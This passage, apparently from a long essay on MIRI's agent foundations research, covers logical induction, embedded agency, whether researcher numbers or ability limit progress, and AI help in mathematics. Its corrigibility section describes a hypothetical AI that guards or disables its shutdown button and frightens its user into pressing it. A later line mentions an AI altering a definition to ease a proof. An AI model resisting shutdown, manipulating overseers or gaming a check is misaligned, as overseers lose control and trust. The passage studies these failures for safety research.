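| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | 57% | 35% | One found gaps in the proofs, another thought it added very little |
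| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

Soares was too pessimistic about the first paper, which he had given only a 10% chance of a good review, and too confident about the result on unbounded delays. He had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called that result incorrect, but a reviewer found several problems in its proofs and suspected that they could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

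On the whole, Soares expected lukewarm reviews, and MIRI got them. Because both sides expected such reviews, they do little to settle who was right. Suppose a believer in *Inductive Coherence* gave an 80% chance of a reaction short of "good", as Soares did, and a sceptic gave 95%. Someone undecided between them should then move only from 50% to 54% in the sceptic's favour. This also makes MIRI's case hard to test, because the unenthusiastic reviews it predicted count only slightly against it.

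Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to judging the work by how hard the mathematics looked. In an email that Soares reprinted, he wrote that progress in AI safety at this stage mainly meant clarifying the problems. His example was an AI with an off switch. People used to joke that holding the switch might be dangerous. Stuart Armstrong then proposed a way to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone pressed it. The proposal failed completely, but it gave researchers a definite problem to work on. Yudkowsky expected the eventual solutions to have very simple cores that reviewers who hadn't struggled with the problem would think they could have found themselves. If he is right, a reviewer of technical papers could miss much of the progress, but outsiders would also have few ways to tell real progress from a clearer description of the same confusion.

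The most serious limitation was that MIRI hadn't yet written up its best result, logical induction. Christiano and Dewey heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews, but none of the outside academics saw it. Two of the papers they did see were steps towards it. *Inductive Coherence* describes a method for assigning probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two claims known to be incompatible add up to at most 1. The paper on unbounded delays is about learning statistical patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi. Soares agreed that neither was compelling on its own. The simple methods for the two tasks didn't work together, which interested MIRI, and its attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

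### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a 30% probability. Every day a theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, and the reasoner sets new prices.

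The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit these prices. A trader is efficient, roughly, if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount.

No efficient trader can predict whether a statement like "the nth digit of pi is a 7" is true when the digit is far enough out. If the reasoner kept pricing shares in these statements at 5 cents, a trader could keep buying them and make about 5 cents per share on average, because about one in ten would pay out $1. If the price stayed at 20 cents, the trader could profit by selling. Only a price of 10 cents leaves no such opportunity, so the reasoner's probability for these statements approaches one in ten.

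A trader can also help without knowing what a statement means. If one share in the statement and one in its negation together cost less than $1, buying both guarantees a profit, because exactly one of them will pay $1. These trades push the prices towards logical consistency.

The algorithm that sets the prices works like this:

1. It lists all the efficient traders and considers more of them each day.
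2. It combines them into a single trading firm. Trader number k, limited to losing b dollars, gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the firm's total risk stays finite.
3. It searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount that day, whichever statements turn out to be true. These become the day's probabilities.
4. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too. Step 3 rules that out, so no efficient trader can.

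In step 3, traders must change their orders gradually as prices change, which guarantees that a stable price exists. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, no price would be stable. The restriction lets a logical inductor (a reasoner that meets the criterion) have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without running into the usual paradoxes.

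The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1950 that ordinary probability theory has no room for uncertainty about logical facts, and later authors proposed properties that a good replacement should have. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list twelve such properties in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). They designed logical inductors to meet only two, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow.

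This took very little labour, since all of MIRI's agent foundations work from the start of 2015 to September 2016, on every subject, came to less than ten researcher-years. But the team built on earlier work, including decades of academic papers on logic and probability.

### What the funder made of it

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million a year it had decided against in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017), one of the main reasons was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher, described as generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants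 in AI safety by then, and worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research", but it now saw a much stronger case for a nontrivial chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. When Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2.65 million over two years, it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. Logical induction therefore changed the size of the grants more than the funder's opinion of the research. A single enthusiastic review is also weak evidence, though this reviewer had the advantage of judging MIRI's strongest work.

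### What logical induction left open

Garrabrant and colleagues call their result a partial solution and acknowledge its faults. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but this matters less because they meant it as a theoretical ideal that might later inspire practical methods. Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable prediction method behind AIXI, similarly inspired methods that combine the advice of many predictors.

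More researchers may find faster algorithms, but no logical inductor can come with a computable deadline for recognising theorems. Suppose we could calculate, for any provable statement, a day by which its price would be above 99 cents, and likewise for 99.9 cents and every stricter level. The price of an unprovable statement eventually settles below $1, so it would miss one of these deadlines. We could then find out whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof and checking the deadlines at the same time. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no computer program can do this for every statement.

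A logical inductor also has no obvious way to focus its computing time on one question, as an AI would need to do to check whether a particular bridge design was safe. The algorithm also explains little about how scientists come up with new theories. Einstein's theory of gravity gained strong support by explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had long known about. A logical inductor can also find new patterns in old data, but it does so by going through every efficient method in turn.

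The remaining gap, which matters most for agent foundations, is in reasoning about what would follow from a statement already proved false. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Since the proof appeared in 1994, assuming the theorem is false leads to a contradiction, and a contradiction implies every statement. An agent choosing between the five-dollar and the ten-dollar bill has the same problem once it has proved which one it will take. A logical inductor may well have reasonable beliefs about the other bill before it finds the proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues had no theorem guaranteeing that it would. Their result on logical uncertainty therefore didn't solve the decision theory problem that had helped motivate it.

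Three years later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical uncertainty among the major open problems, and described logical induction as "an early attempt".

### Embedded agency in 2025

The 2019 survey describes other partial results with similar limits. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent does whatever it would have committed to before learning its present situation. Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show why this can help. Alice draws a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. When she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, she loses 25 cents every time. Under updateless decision theory, she never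 shows it. But the theory relies on an earlier self who could foresee every possible situation, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world.

The survey reports proofs about tiling agents only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough result instead of the best one.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Cole Wyeth and AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, reassesses part of the field. AIXI can't represent itself as part of its world, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter discuss several attempts to fix this and are most complimentary about one from MIRI that uses reflective oracles.

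An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, and it avoids paradoxes by sometimes answering at random. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers each way half the time, the program outputs each number half the time, and neither answer is wrong. An agent with such an oracle can model other agents as powerful as itself, which AIXI can't.

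Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Their main reason is a theorem that an ordinary computer can approximate such an oracle by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. It comes from *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, the paper on Soares's list that Open Philanthropy didn't review. Wyeth and Hutter were also using reflective oracles in new work on a later variant of AIXI that is uncertain about its own behaviour. So the 2016 review missed at least one result that specialists were still building on nine years later.

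They also name a serious limitation, which is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. It therefore isn't clear how the theory would apply to an AI that improves itself, the situation studied in work on tiling agents. Their assessment covers only variants of AIXI and leaves out updateless decision theory and Kosoy's work. They aren't disinterested either, since Hutter invented the model they are trying to repair, and two people who co-wrote the grain of truth paper were collaborating with them on the new work.

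Wyeth and Hutter examined the most obvious way to embed AIXI, which is having it predict its own actions by the same method it uses for everything else. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail. It can fail in a world that only repeats the agent's last action back to it, if an adversary picks the actions. But a small correction to the probabilities lets the agent learn any deterministic computable world. It is still unknown whether the uncorrected version would fail when it chooses its own actions.

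### Tractable problems or a long way to go

On an optimistic reading, these results suggest that the problems may be tractable but have had too little work. A few people met ten old requirements with one idea, and found a way for agents to reason about their equals, in fewer working hours than many university departments put in each year.

On a pessimistic reading, the results don't combine into a solution. Reflective oracles allow an agent to reason about other agents, but they require unlimited computing power. Logical induction covers reasoning with limited computing power but not decision-making. If good results still leave the main questions open, a solution may be very far off.

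We can compare these readings by imagining that a solution consists of equal steps, which researchers must finish in order at a constant success rate.

| What a solution needs | Total researcher-years | Chance of at least one step after 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 100 researcher-years | 1,000 | 42% |
| 1,000 steps of 100 researcher-years | 100,000 | 42% |
| 10 steps of 10,000 researcher-years | 100,000 | 0.5% |

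If logical induction was a real step, it is strong evidence against the last row, where the problems are so hard that a small team can make no headway. But we would expect the same early progress under either of the first two rows, although one total is a hundred times the other. From a finished step we can estimate roughly how long a step takes, but we learn almost nothing about how many remain.

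Logical induction may also not be a step towards a solution. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that this research direction would matter much for safety, and Wentworth thinks the result adds little to a general theory of agency. If they are right, logical induction is weaker evidence against the last row too.

Early results may also have been the easiest to find. Soares wrote that MIRI's most interesting discoveries came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning questions that didn't suit the standard methods of computer science. This helps explain how such a small number of people found anything new, but it also suggests that later results could take more work. We also can't measure how much work remains by counting requirements. Logical induction met twelve and left at least four open, but those four include nearly everything an AI would need to use it.

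The best evidence that the field had too few researchers is the work it left undone. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the obvious version of embedded AIXI by adapting theorems from 2011. Anyone familiar with those theorems could have done the same during the 14 years in between, and a field with a few hundred researchers would probably have done it much sooner. More researchers would therefore very likely have produced more results of this size. It doesn't follow that they would have solved the main problems, because this analysis closed only a small gap and opened several new ones.

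## Whether the record can separate too little effort from too little ability

Someone who thinks MIRI's researchers weren't able enough can accept that a larger field would have published more. On this view, the extra people would have closed more small gaps but left the main problems open.

To test this, we need a formula that includes ability. Let N be the researcher-years worked so far, and let D be the average number that a reference group, say the best mathematicians alive, would need to solve the problem. Let q be how much one of the actual researchers gets done on it in a year, relative to a member of the reference group. The quality-adjusted effort is Nq, and the chance of success is 1 − exp(−Nq/D).

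Suppose 50 researcher-years have gone into a problem. If the researchers are as good as the reference group (q = 1) and the problem needs 1,000 researcher-years, the chance that it is still open is exp(−0.05), or 95%. If they are half as productive and the problem is half as hard (q = 0.5 and D = 500), the chance is again 95%, so failure gives us no reason to prefer either explanation. More years of failure wouldn't help, because the two chances stay equal however large N becomes. We can learn only about D/q, the number of years that these particular people would need.

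Under both explanations, another 500 researcher-years from people like those who have already worked on the problems would have a 39% chance of success. A funder could double the rate of progress by recruiting the best mathematicians alive if q = 0.5, but not if q = 1, because MIRI would already have had people that good.

To find out which is true, we would need to see how the same people do on a different problem. Suppose they spent 50 researcher-years on one that takes the reference group 50 on average. They would have a 63% chance of solving it if q = 1 and a 39% chance if q = 0.5, so success would favour q = 1 by 1.6 to 1. We could not learn that much about q from any number of failed years on the original problem.

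Nobody has run this test, but Paul Christiano guessed how it would turn out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is hard came largely from Yudkowsky's own experience working on it. Christiano objected that society had put very little total effort into the problem. He also thought MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concluded that we mostly don't know how hard alignment is, though it may well be very hard.

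Christiano is saying that MIRI's q was low, but this doesn't support the case for human intelligence amplification. If MIRI was less capable than ordinary research fields, the obvious remedy is to recruit from those fields. Amplification is necessary only if *everyone* alive is too far below the required level. Christiano's opinion of MIRI also isn't independent of Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, because he was one of the review's four advisers.

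### If there is a minimum ability

The formula assumes that less able people are only slower, but at some tasks they never succeed. A thousand people who can't read music won't sight-read a sonata, however long they try. On the threshold view, agent foundations is such a task, and q is zero for anyone below a certain level of ability.

If MIRI's researchers were below the ability threshold, they were certain to fail. If there is no threshold and the problem takes 1,000 researcher-years on average, they had a 95% chance of failing in the 50 they worked. Their failure therefore favours the threshold view by only about 1.05 to 1, which should move someone who was undecided from 50% to 51%. It would take about 3,000 failed researcher-years to favour that view by 20 to 1.

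The evidence is somewhat stronger if we don't assume a particular difficulty. The right-hand column of this table uses the log-uniform prior from 1 to a million researcher-years.

| Researcher-years without success | Odds for a threshold, if the problem otherwise needs 1,000 | Odds for a threshold, if its difficulty is otherwise unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 55 (narrow count) | 1.06 to 1 | 1.41 to 1 |
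| 135 (middle count) | 1.14 to 1 | 1.55 to 1 |
| 500 (wide count) | 1.65 to 1 | 1.82 to 1 |
| 3,000 | 20 to 1 | 2.38 to 1 |

The right-hand column starts higher because even a little failed work is surprising if the problem might have been easy. It then rises very slowly, because a problem that needs 500,000 researcher-years looks just like an impossible one for a long time. With this prior, the odds don't reach 20 to 1 until about 500,000 researcher-years of work have failed to solve the problem.

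Even if there is a threshold of ability, some living people may be above it. Suppose that one in 100 of the people MIRI might have hired could make real progress. If MIRI had picked the 21 people named in its 2015 to 2017 reviews at random, there would be an 81% chance that none of them could. Among 500 random recruits, there would almost certainly be at least one who could. If the figure is one in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one among 500 is 39%. MIRI's selection should have improved on these odds, but it chose people partly for sharing the existing team's research taste, which may not be the ability needed to make progress.

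A reader of Christiano's post asked whether intellectual progress depends on a field's total intelligence or on its most intelligent member. The reader thought that a naive reading of history favours the most intelligent member, since much of what people know follows from the work of fewer than 100 thinkers. But larger fields tend to have more able top researchers. If ability follows a bell curve, the most able of 30 randomly chosen researchers will be about 2 standard deviations above the average, and the most able of 3,000 about 3.5. Hiring more researchers can therefore also raise the ability of a field's best researcher, though no higher than that of the most able person who exists.

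### The case that nobody alive is able enough

Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument that doesn't depend on how many years of work have failed. They write on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that some problems may be "legitimately out of reach" for even the top human scientists, or at least out of reach in the time available. Christiano partly agrees. He writes that researchers in many fields choose problems that look just about solvable, whereas people chose alignment because it is important, without anyone making sure that it was tractable.

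Benson-Tilsen, who joined MIRI's research staff in 2017, is more definite. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he concluded after seven years at MIRI that he wasn't smart enough to solve the problem, and he doesn't think anyone else is either. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he writes that getting safely through the creation of general AI will probably require philosophy that the current population can't do in the few decades available. He aims to create many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above the mean.

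That is beyond what any recruiter could find. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion is at least six standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a trillion is at least seven. Among eight billion people, about eight would reach six standard deviations and almost certainly none would reach seven.

But neither Benson-Tilsen, in his written argument, nor Yudkowsky, in his public statements, claims a strict threshold. Benson-Tilsen's claim includes a time limit. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky expects that people could work out alignment "with unlimited time and unlimited retries". In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (*Time*, 2023), he noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present abilities, and wrote that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. He and Soares also expect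 that the work would take many amplified researchers.

So their position is closer to a low q and a short deadline than to a q of zero. If so, raising N tenfold does as much good as raising q tenfold. MIRI could in principle go from four researchers to forty with enough money and a very good recruiter, although it found such people hard to hire even when it had the money. Making each of the four ten times as productive would require technology that nobody has yet.

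### What researchers learned by failing

People who work on a problem learn more than whether they solved it. Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it. MIRI researchers named the problem in 2014 and studied a very simple version, an AI with a button that switches it from one goal to another. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe what went wrong. The LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reprints their account.

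Suppose the AI's normal goal is to follow instructions, and pressing the button should make it shut down cleanly. The AI scores every outcome by how well it meets the current goal and picks the action with the highest expected score.

1. The programmers write code that swaps the goals when someone presses the button. While the AI still has its original goal, it expects to score worse on that goal after a swap. It therefore guards the button or deletes the code.
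2. They replace the two goals with one that covers both cases. It rewards following instructions if nobody has pressed the button, and shutting down if somebody has. The AI now keeps the code, but it wants whichever case scores higher. If it expects 10 points for working and 5 for shutting down, it stops people from pressing the button.
3. They adjust the scores so that both cases are worth 10. The AI doesn't care about the button until it has a setback, such as a broken delivery van, and can expect only 6 points for working. Shutting down is then worth more, so the AI tries to frighten its user into pressing the button.

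Another proposal is equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. That AI has a reason to plan to frighten its user into pressing the button after any setback. Since it is certain that nobody will press the button, having this plan lets it conclude that there won't be any setbacks.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that if a toy model has this many difficulties, a real AI will have at least as many. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an early draft of their website gave their technical intuitions from this work as the real reason they were so confident that the problem is hard.

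This evidence stands even though few people tried, because the three steps show why each fix fails, and those reasons would be the same if thousands of people had looked for them. But with so little effort, researchers may have seen only a small part of the problem. MIRI ran workshops with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and none of them had a really good idea. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that this didn't exhaust the subject, and that humanity hasn't come remotely close to working as hard on it as on string theory. Christiano wrote that MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable.

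Readers of the LessWrong post described what a more thorough search might look like. One objected that MIRI's original paper considered only agents that maximise an expected score, and thought the reasons for this were weak. Another would have expected about 20 papers, each relaxing the assumptions in several ways, with impossibility proofs and proofs of how to get around them.

Another reader thought of a fix in a few seconds and couldn't find a fault in it after a few minutes. The fix was very similar to an old idea of Stuart Armstrong's combined with a known improvement. The reader believed that it fully solved the narrow problem of the button, and wondered why the book still treated that problem as open. Either the book is wrong about this, or the reader had the sort of false confidence it warns about.

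### Benson-Tilsen's estimate

Benson-Tilsen also assessed the progress of existing research in a comment on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a research mathematician. He wrote that if you tripled all the alignment research he knew of from the past two decades, "it still doesn't even come close to solving alignment", though he called this estimate very rough.

He was talking about all alignment research, a far larger body of work than agent foundations. In 2025 alone, technical safety organisations put in more than four times the middle count for agent foundations. He also judged difficulty by comparing what researchers have found with what he thinks a solution would require, rather than by the number of failed years. He could make the same comparison if only two people had ever worked on alignment.

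The estimate alone doesn't show that people lack the ability to solve the problem. If three times the existing research would cover a tenth of the problem, and progress is linear, then 30 times as much would cover all of it, and people alive today could do that much work. To conclude that they aren't able enough, we also need Benson-Tilsen's reasons for thinking that more people wouldn't help.

His main reason is that pointing people at the parts of the problem that matter hasn't worked. In his experience, people seem unwilling to keep a large question open for years while still making cumulative progress on it. He suggests several causes, including overconfidence, a lack of "security mindset" (roughly, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail), and researchers being "not high g enough" (g is general intelligence). He doesn't know which is right, and says he may be deluded.

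Only one of those causes is a lack of intelligence. Overconfidence and impatience are partly habits, and funders could choose people with better habits or pay people to think about one question for ten years. Benson-Tilsen also mentions Alexander Grothendieck and Peter Scholze, two mathematicians famous for rebuilding the concepts of their subjects. That skill may be what alignment needs. It is extraordinarily rare, but people can have it without any enhancement.

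### Recognising a solution

A better argument that ability matters more than the number of researchers is Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a field has to recognise a solution as well as find one.

Suppose that 1% of proposed solutions are right, and that researchers accept 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. About 8% of the accepted proposals would be right. Ten times as many researchers might produce ten times as many proposals, but about 92% of the accepted ones would still be wrong. If researchers became better at judging proposals and accepted only 0.1% of the wrong ones, about 90% of the accepted proposals would be right.

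Having more researchers can help here too if they check one another's work independently. Requiring proposals to pass two checks, each as reliable as the original one, raises the share of accepted proposals that are right to 45%, and requiring three raises it to 88%. Extra checks don't help if the checkers all make the same mistakes. A hundred alchemists could have agreed on a recipe for gold because they shared a wrong theory of metals.

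Christiano is more optimistic about checking. He thinks that in almost every area of research and development, verifying an idea is much easier than coming up with it. But in most areas people can test an idea by building it, and Christiano agrees that some of the highest-level questions about alignment will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. The case for amplification therefore depends heavily on how much checking can achieve without a decisive experiment.

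### Who has tried

Hardly any of the most able people have tried to solve these problems, which makes the claim that nobody alive could solve them less convincing. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* says its author knew of only one other academic mathematician who wrote about the danger of extinction from AI, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and gone to work on safety at OpenAI. Other top mathematicians, some with decades of experience running leading research groups, were joining OpenAI without having thought about the danger for even five minutes.

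Many mathematicians wanted to contribute to AI safety but had no clear way to do so, according to the organisers of the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, which ran for about six weeks in late 2025. That programme was mainly about understanding neural networks, so even those who attended may not have worked on agent foundations.

MIRI did try to interest mathematicians. One participant in the 2026 discussion recalled that in about 2012 to 2014, MIRI's staff often described alignment as more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem, and tried to divide it into problems that would appeal to mathematicians. The participant asked whether turning open problems into neat puzzles had ever accomplished anything. Another mathematician was starting a similar effort in 2026, a public collection of open problems in eight research agendas.

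Some evidence suggests that accomplished mathematicians would get stuck too. One commenter thought many problems in agent foundations are either ill-defined or too hard. Agents that search for proofs run into the general difficulty of proving things about programs, and mathematicians usually make progress only in areas with more structure. To reason about what would follow if a proved theorem were false, someone first has to decide what properties such reasoning should have, which is a philosophical question. A working mathematician who occasionally thinks about these problems had the same impression.

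This is a judgement about the content of the problems, so it carries some weight even though few people hold it. But occasional thought is very different from ten years of full-time work. If the problems are hard because nobody has stated them properly, a mathematician excellent at solving stated problems may also have a low q here, and a good philosopher might do better.

People who think more researchers would be enough have no better evidence. If q = 1 and D = 1,000, a further 3,000 researcher-years would have a 95% chance of solving the problem. If everyone alive is below the threshold, they would have no chance. The first 50 researcher-years favour the second possibility by 1.05 to 1, so they give no reason to expect a larger field to succeed. Nobody has tried either a large field or amplified researchers.

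### The years before amplified researchers arrive

Amplification would also take a long time. Benson-Tilsen expects the method that works to be germline engineering, which means creating a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high intelligence. Scientists still have to solve some basic problems before they can do this safely, and then the baby has to grow up. His optimistic upper limit for gene editing in adult brains is an intelligence gain of two or three standard deviations. His *FAQ* addresses the common objection that general AI will probably arrive within a decade or two, before any of this could help.

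If governments stopped the race to superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, there would be time, while the children grew up, to test whether the problem has only lacked effort. A hundred researchers working for 25 years would put in 2,500 researcher-years, costing roughly $625 million to $940 million at Open Philanthropy's 2016 estimate. If the problem needs 1,000 researcher-years and the new recruits are as good as the reference group, they would have a 92% chance of solving it. Failure would favour an ability threshold over a problem of that difficulty with no threshold by about 12 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than MIRI's history can provide. The test would still be inconclusive if the problem needs 100,000 researcher-years, because the field would then have a 98% chance of failing even with no threshold.

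## What added labour in 2025 and 2026 shows

AI could provide a much quicker test than 25 years of recruiting. In July 2026 it resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old question about polynomial functions, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Mathematicians have also used Anthropic and OpenAI models to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Scientific American reported that it was the first solved in 20 years. If agent foundations has mainly lacked labour, the same systems should be able to speed it up. So far, people seem to have tried them on only a small part of the field.

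### The problems people have given to AI

The clearest success is in open-source game theory, which studies programs that can read each other's code before they act. It is closely related to tiling agents, because in both a program has to prove things about another program that can also prove things. The programs usually play the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection.

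A program called DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. CupodBot searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates unless it finds one. In 2022 Andrew Critch, a former MIRI researcher, and two colleagues asked what happens when these two programs meet, and left it as an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, answered it with this argument:

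1. In their proof system, "cooperate" and "defect" are two symbols that obey the same axioms. Swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot. It therefore turns a proof that CupodBot cooperates into a proof that DupocBot defects. Either both programs find the proof they want or neither does.
3. Suppose both do. DupocBot has then proved that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot defects, because it found its own proof. The system proves only true statements, so this can't happen.
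4. Neither program finds a proof, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Critch and his colleagues had left the proof system partly unspecified. Duclaux and colleagues chose one in which the two actions are symmetrical, and with that choice the proof is short. This suggests that the problem stayed open for four years because few people worked on it, although short proofs often look easier afterwards than they were to find.

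The team also settled several other open problems from the 2022 paper and refuted one of its examples. Claude agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics in about two months, while the human researchers designed the definitions and statements. Even if all six researchers worked full-time for those two months, their labour totalled one researcher-year.

Some match-ups are still open. They depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search for another proof will fail. Logicians don't know whether a system can prove, in about n symbols, that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. That question may be very hard, but it is precise, so anyone with a strong enough theorem prover can work on it.

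AI has also found a mistake in the field's existing results. In 2019, Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that programs like DupocBot cooperate with copies of themselves. In 2026, while Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, was preparing a collection of open problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's proof and proposed a repair. According to Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and Duclaux and colleagues proved a version of it by computer. The gap had apparently gone unnoticed for seven years, as we would expect in a field with very few people to check its work.

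AI has done much worse at new theory. In *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a LessWrong discussion that began in March 2026, a colleague of David Lorell's wrote that Lorell tries to hand work to a language model about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts, useful for writing code, and sometimes able to finish a dense proof by combining a few known results. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. According to a later reply, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol were definitely better at what earlier models could do fairly well, but it was too early to judge them on new theory.

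That is the experience of one small team, and the models have kept improving. There seems to be no public record of a sustained attempt to solve tiling agents or embedded agency with AI.

### Problems that nobody has stated

A theorem prover can only help with a problem once someone has stated it as a theorem. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* called many of the field's problems ill-defined or too hard, and thought that decision theory, embedded agency and the problem of identifying an AI's concepts were full of ill-defined ones. Their example was counterlogicals, which involve reasoning about what would follow if a proved theorem were false.

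We can see the difficulty by trying to write the problem down. Let C(A, B) be the probability that B would be true if A were true, where the agent has already proved A false. To give the problem to an AI, we need to list the conditions C must meet.

If we require only that C(A, A) = 1 and that C(A, B) and C(A, not B) add up to 1, a trivial rule meets both conditions. It treats A as certain and leaves the probability of every statement that looks unrelated to A unchanged. Under this rule, an agent that has proved that it will take the five-dollar bill would conclude that it would still get $5 if it took the ten.

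No rule can also meet the condition that C(A, B) = 1 whenever A implies B. A false mathematical statement implies both B and not B, so each would need a probability of 1, and together they would add up to 2 instead of 1.

An AI could prove both of these facts almost instantly without bringing us any closer to a solution. We need a list of conditions strong enough to exclude useless rules but weak enough for some rule to meet. Whether a list is right depends on what the reasoning is for, so we can't settle it with a proof. The commenter didn't think this made progress impossible, but said that researchers have to find versions of the problems that are tractable and still relevant to AI.

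People who work on the theory largely agree that the difficulty lies in finding the right concepts and definitions. Alex Altair of Dovetail wrote in *Agent foundations* (2025) that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. In *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a Manifund proposal for up to $30,000, a mathematician planned to write definitions by hand and leave most of the proofs to AI. The mathematician conceded that a lack of good definitions and conjectures holds back theoretical AI safety more than a lack of proofs does, and had also seen an AI change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove.

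Definitions can take up most of the work on a problem. Wentworth estimates their share at 80% for the self-copying bacterium. If the same share applied to a problem that needs 1,000 researcher-years, an AI that did everything else instantly would still leave 800 researcher-years of work on definitions, so the work would go only 1.25 times as fast.

Altair draws a hopeful comparison with computer science. Alan Turing defined computation precisely in 1936, and researchers could then prove a great deal about computers before anyone had built a modern one. A critic replied that computation may be an exception, since many other intuitive ideas have been hard to define neatly. The critic also objected to Altair's view that experiments are of no use to his research, arguing that without them theorists can't easily tell whether an elegant definition describes anything real.

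Logical induction is a more relevant precedent, because logical uncertainty was also a vague problem until MIRI's team found a precise criterion for it. So a few people can be enough to make an ill-defined problem in this field well-defined. But the same team knew about counterlogicals and didn't find a comparable criterion for them.

### Writing the problems down

Levine's survey is meant to give mathematicians problems they can start on without any background in AI safety. In one night in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable generated about 200 pages of candidate problems. Levine then had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each was still open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the first in the survey's accompanying public collection, Math for AI Safety (MAIS).

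So AI can help to state problems as well as solve them. But a precise problem is useful only if its answer would help with the vague problem behind it. One of Levine's problems is to find how quickly proofs grow when a system uses Löb's theorem. An answer would show how much computing power DupocBot needs to cooperate with a copy of itself, but not how an AI should decide whether to trust a successor whose reasoning it can't follow.

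Another problem is how much an observer can learn about an agent's beliefs from its choices. In Levine's example, an agent has to choose between two treatments without knowing which type of patient it is treating. Suppose treatment X can cure only type 1 and treatment Y only type 2. We vary the share of type 1 patients, tell the agent the share, and see when it switches from Y to X. If it switches at 25%, it must expect X to cure type 1 patients three times as often as Y cures type 2 patients, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

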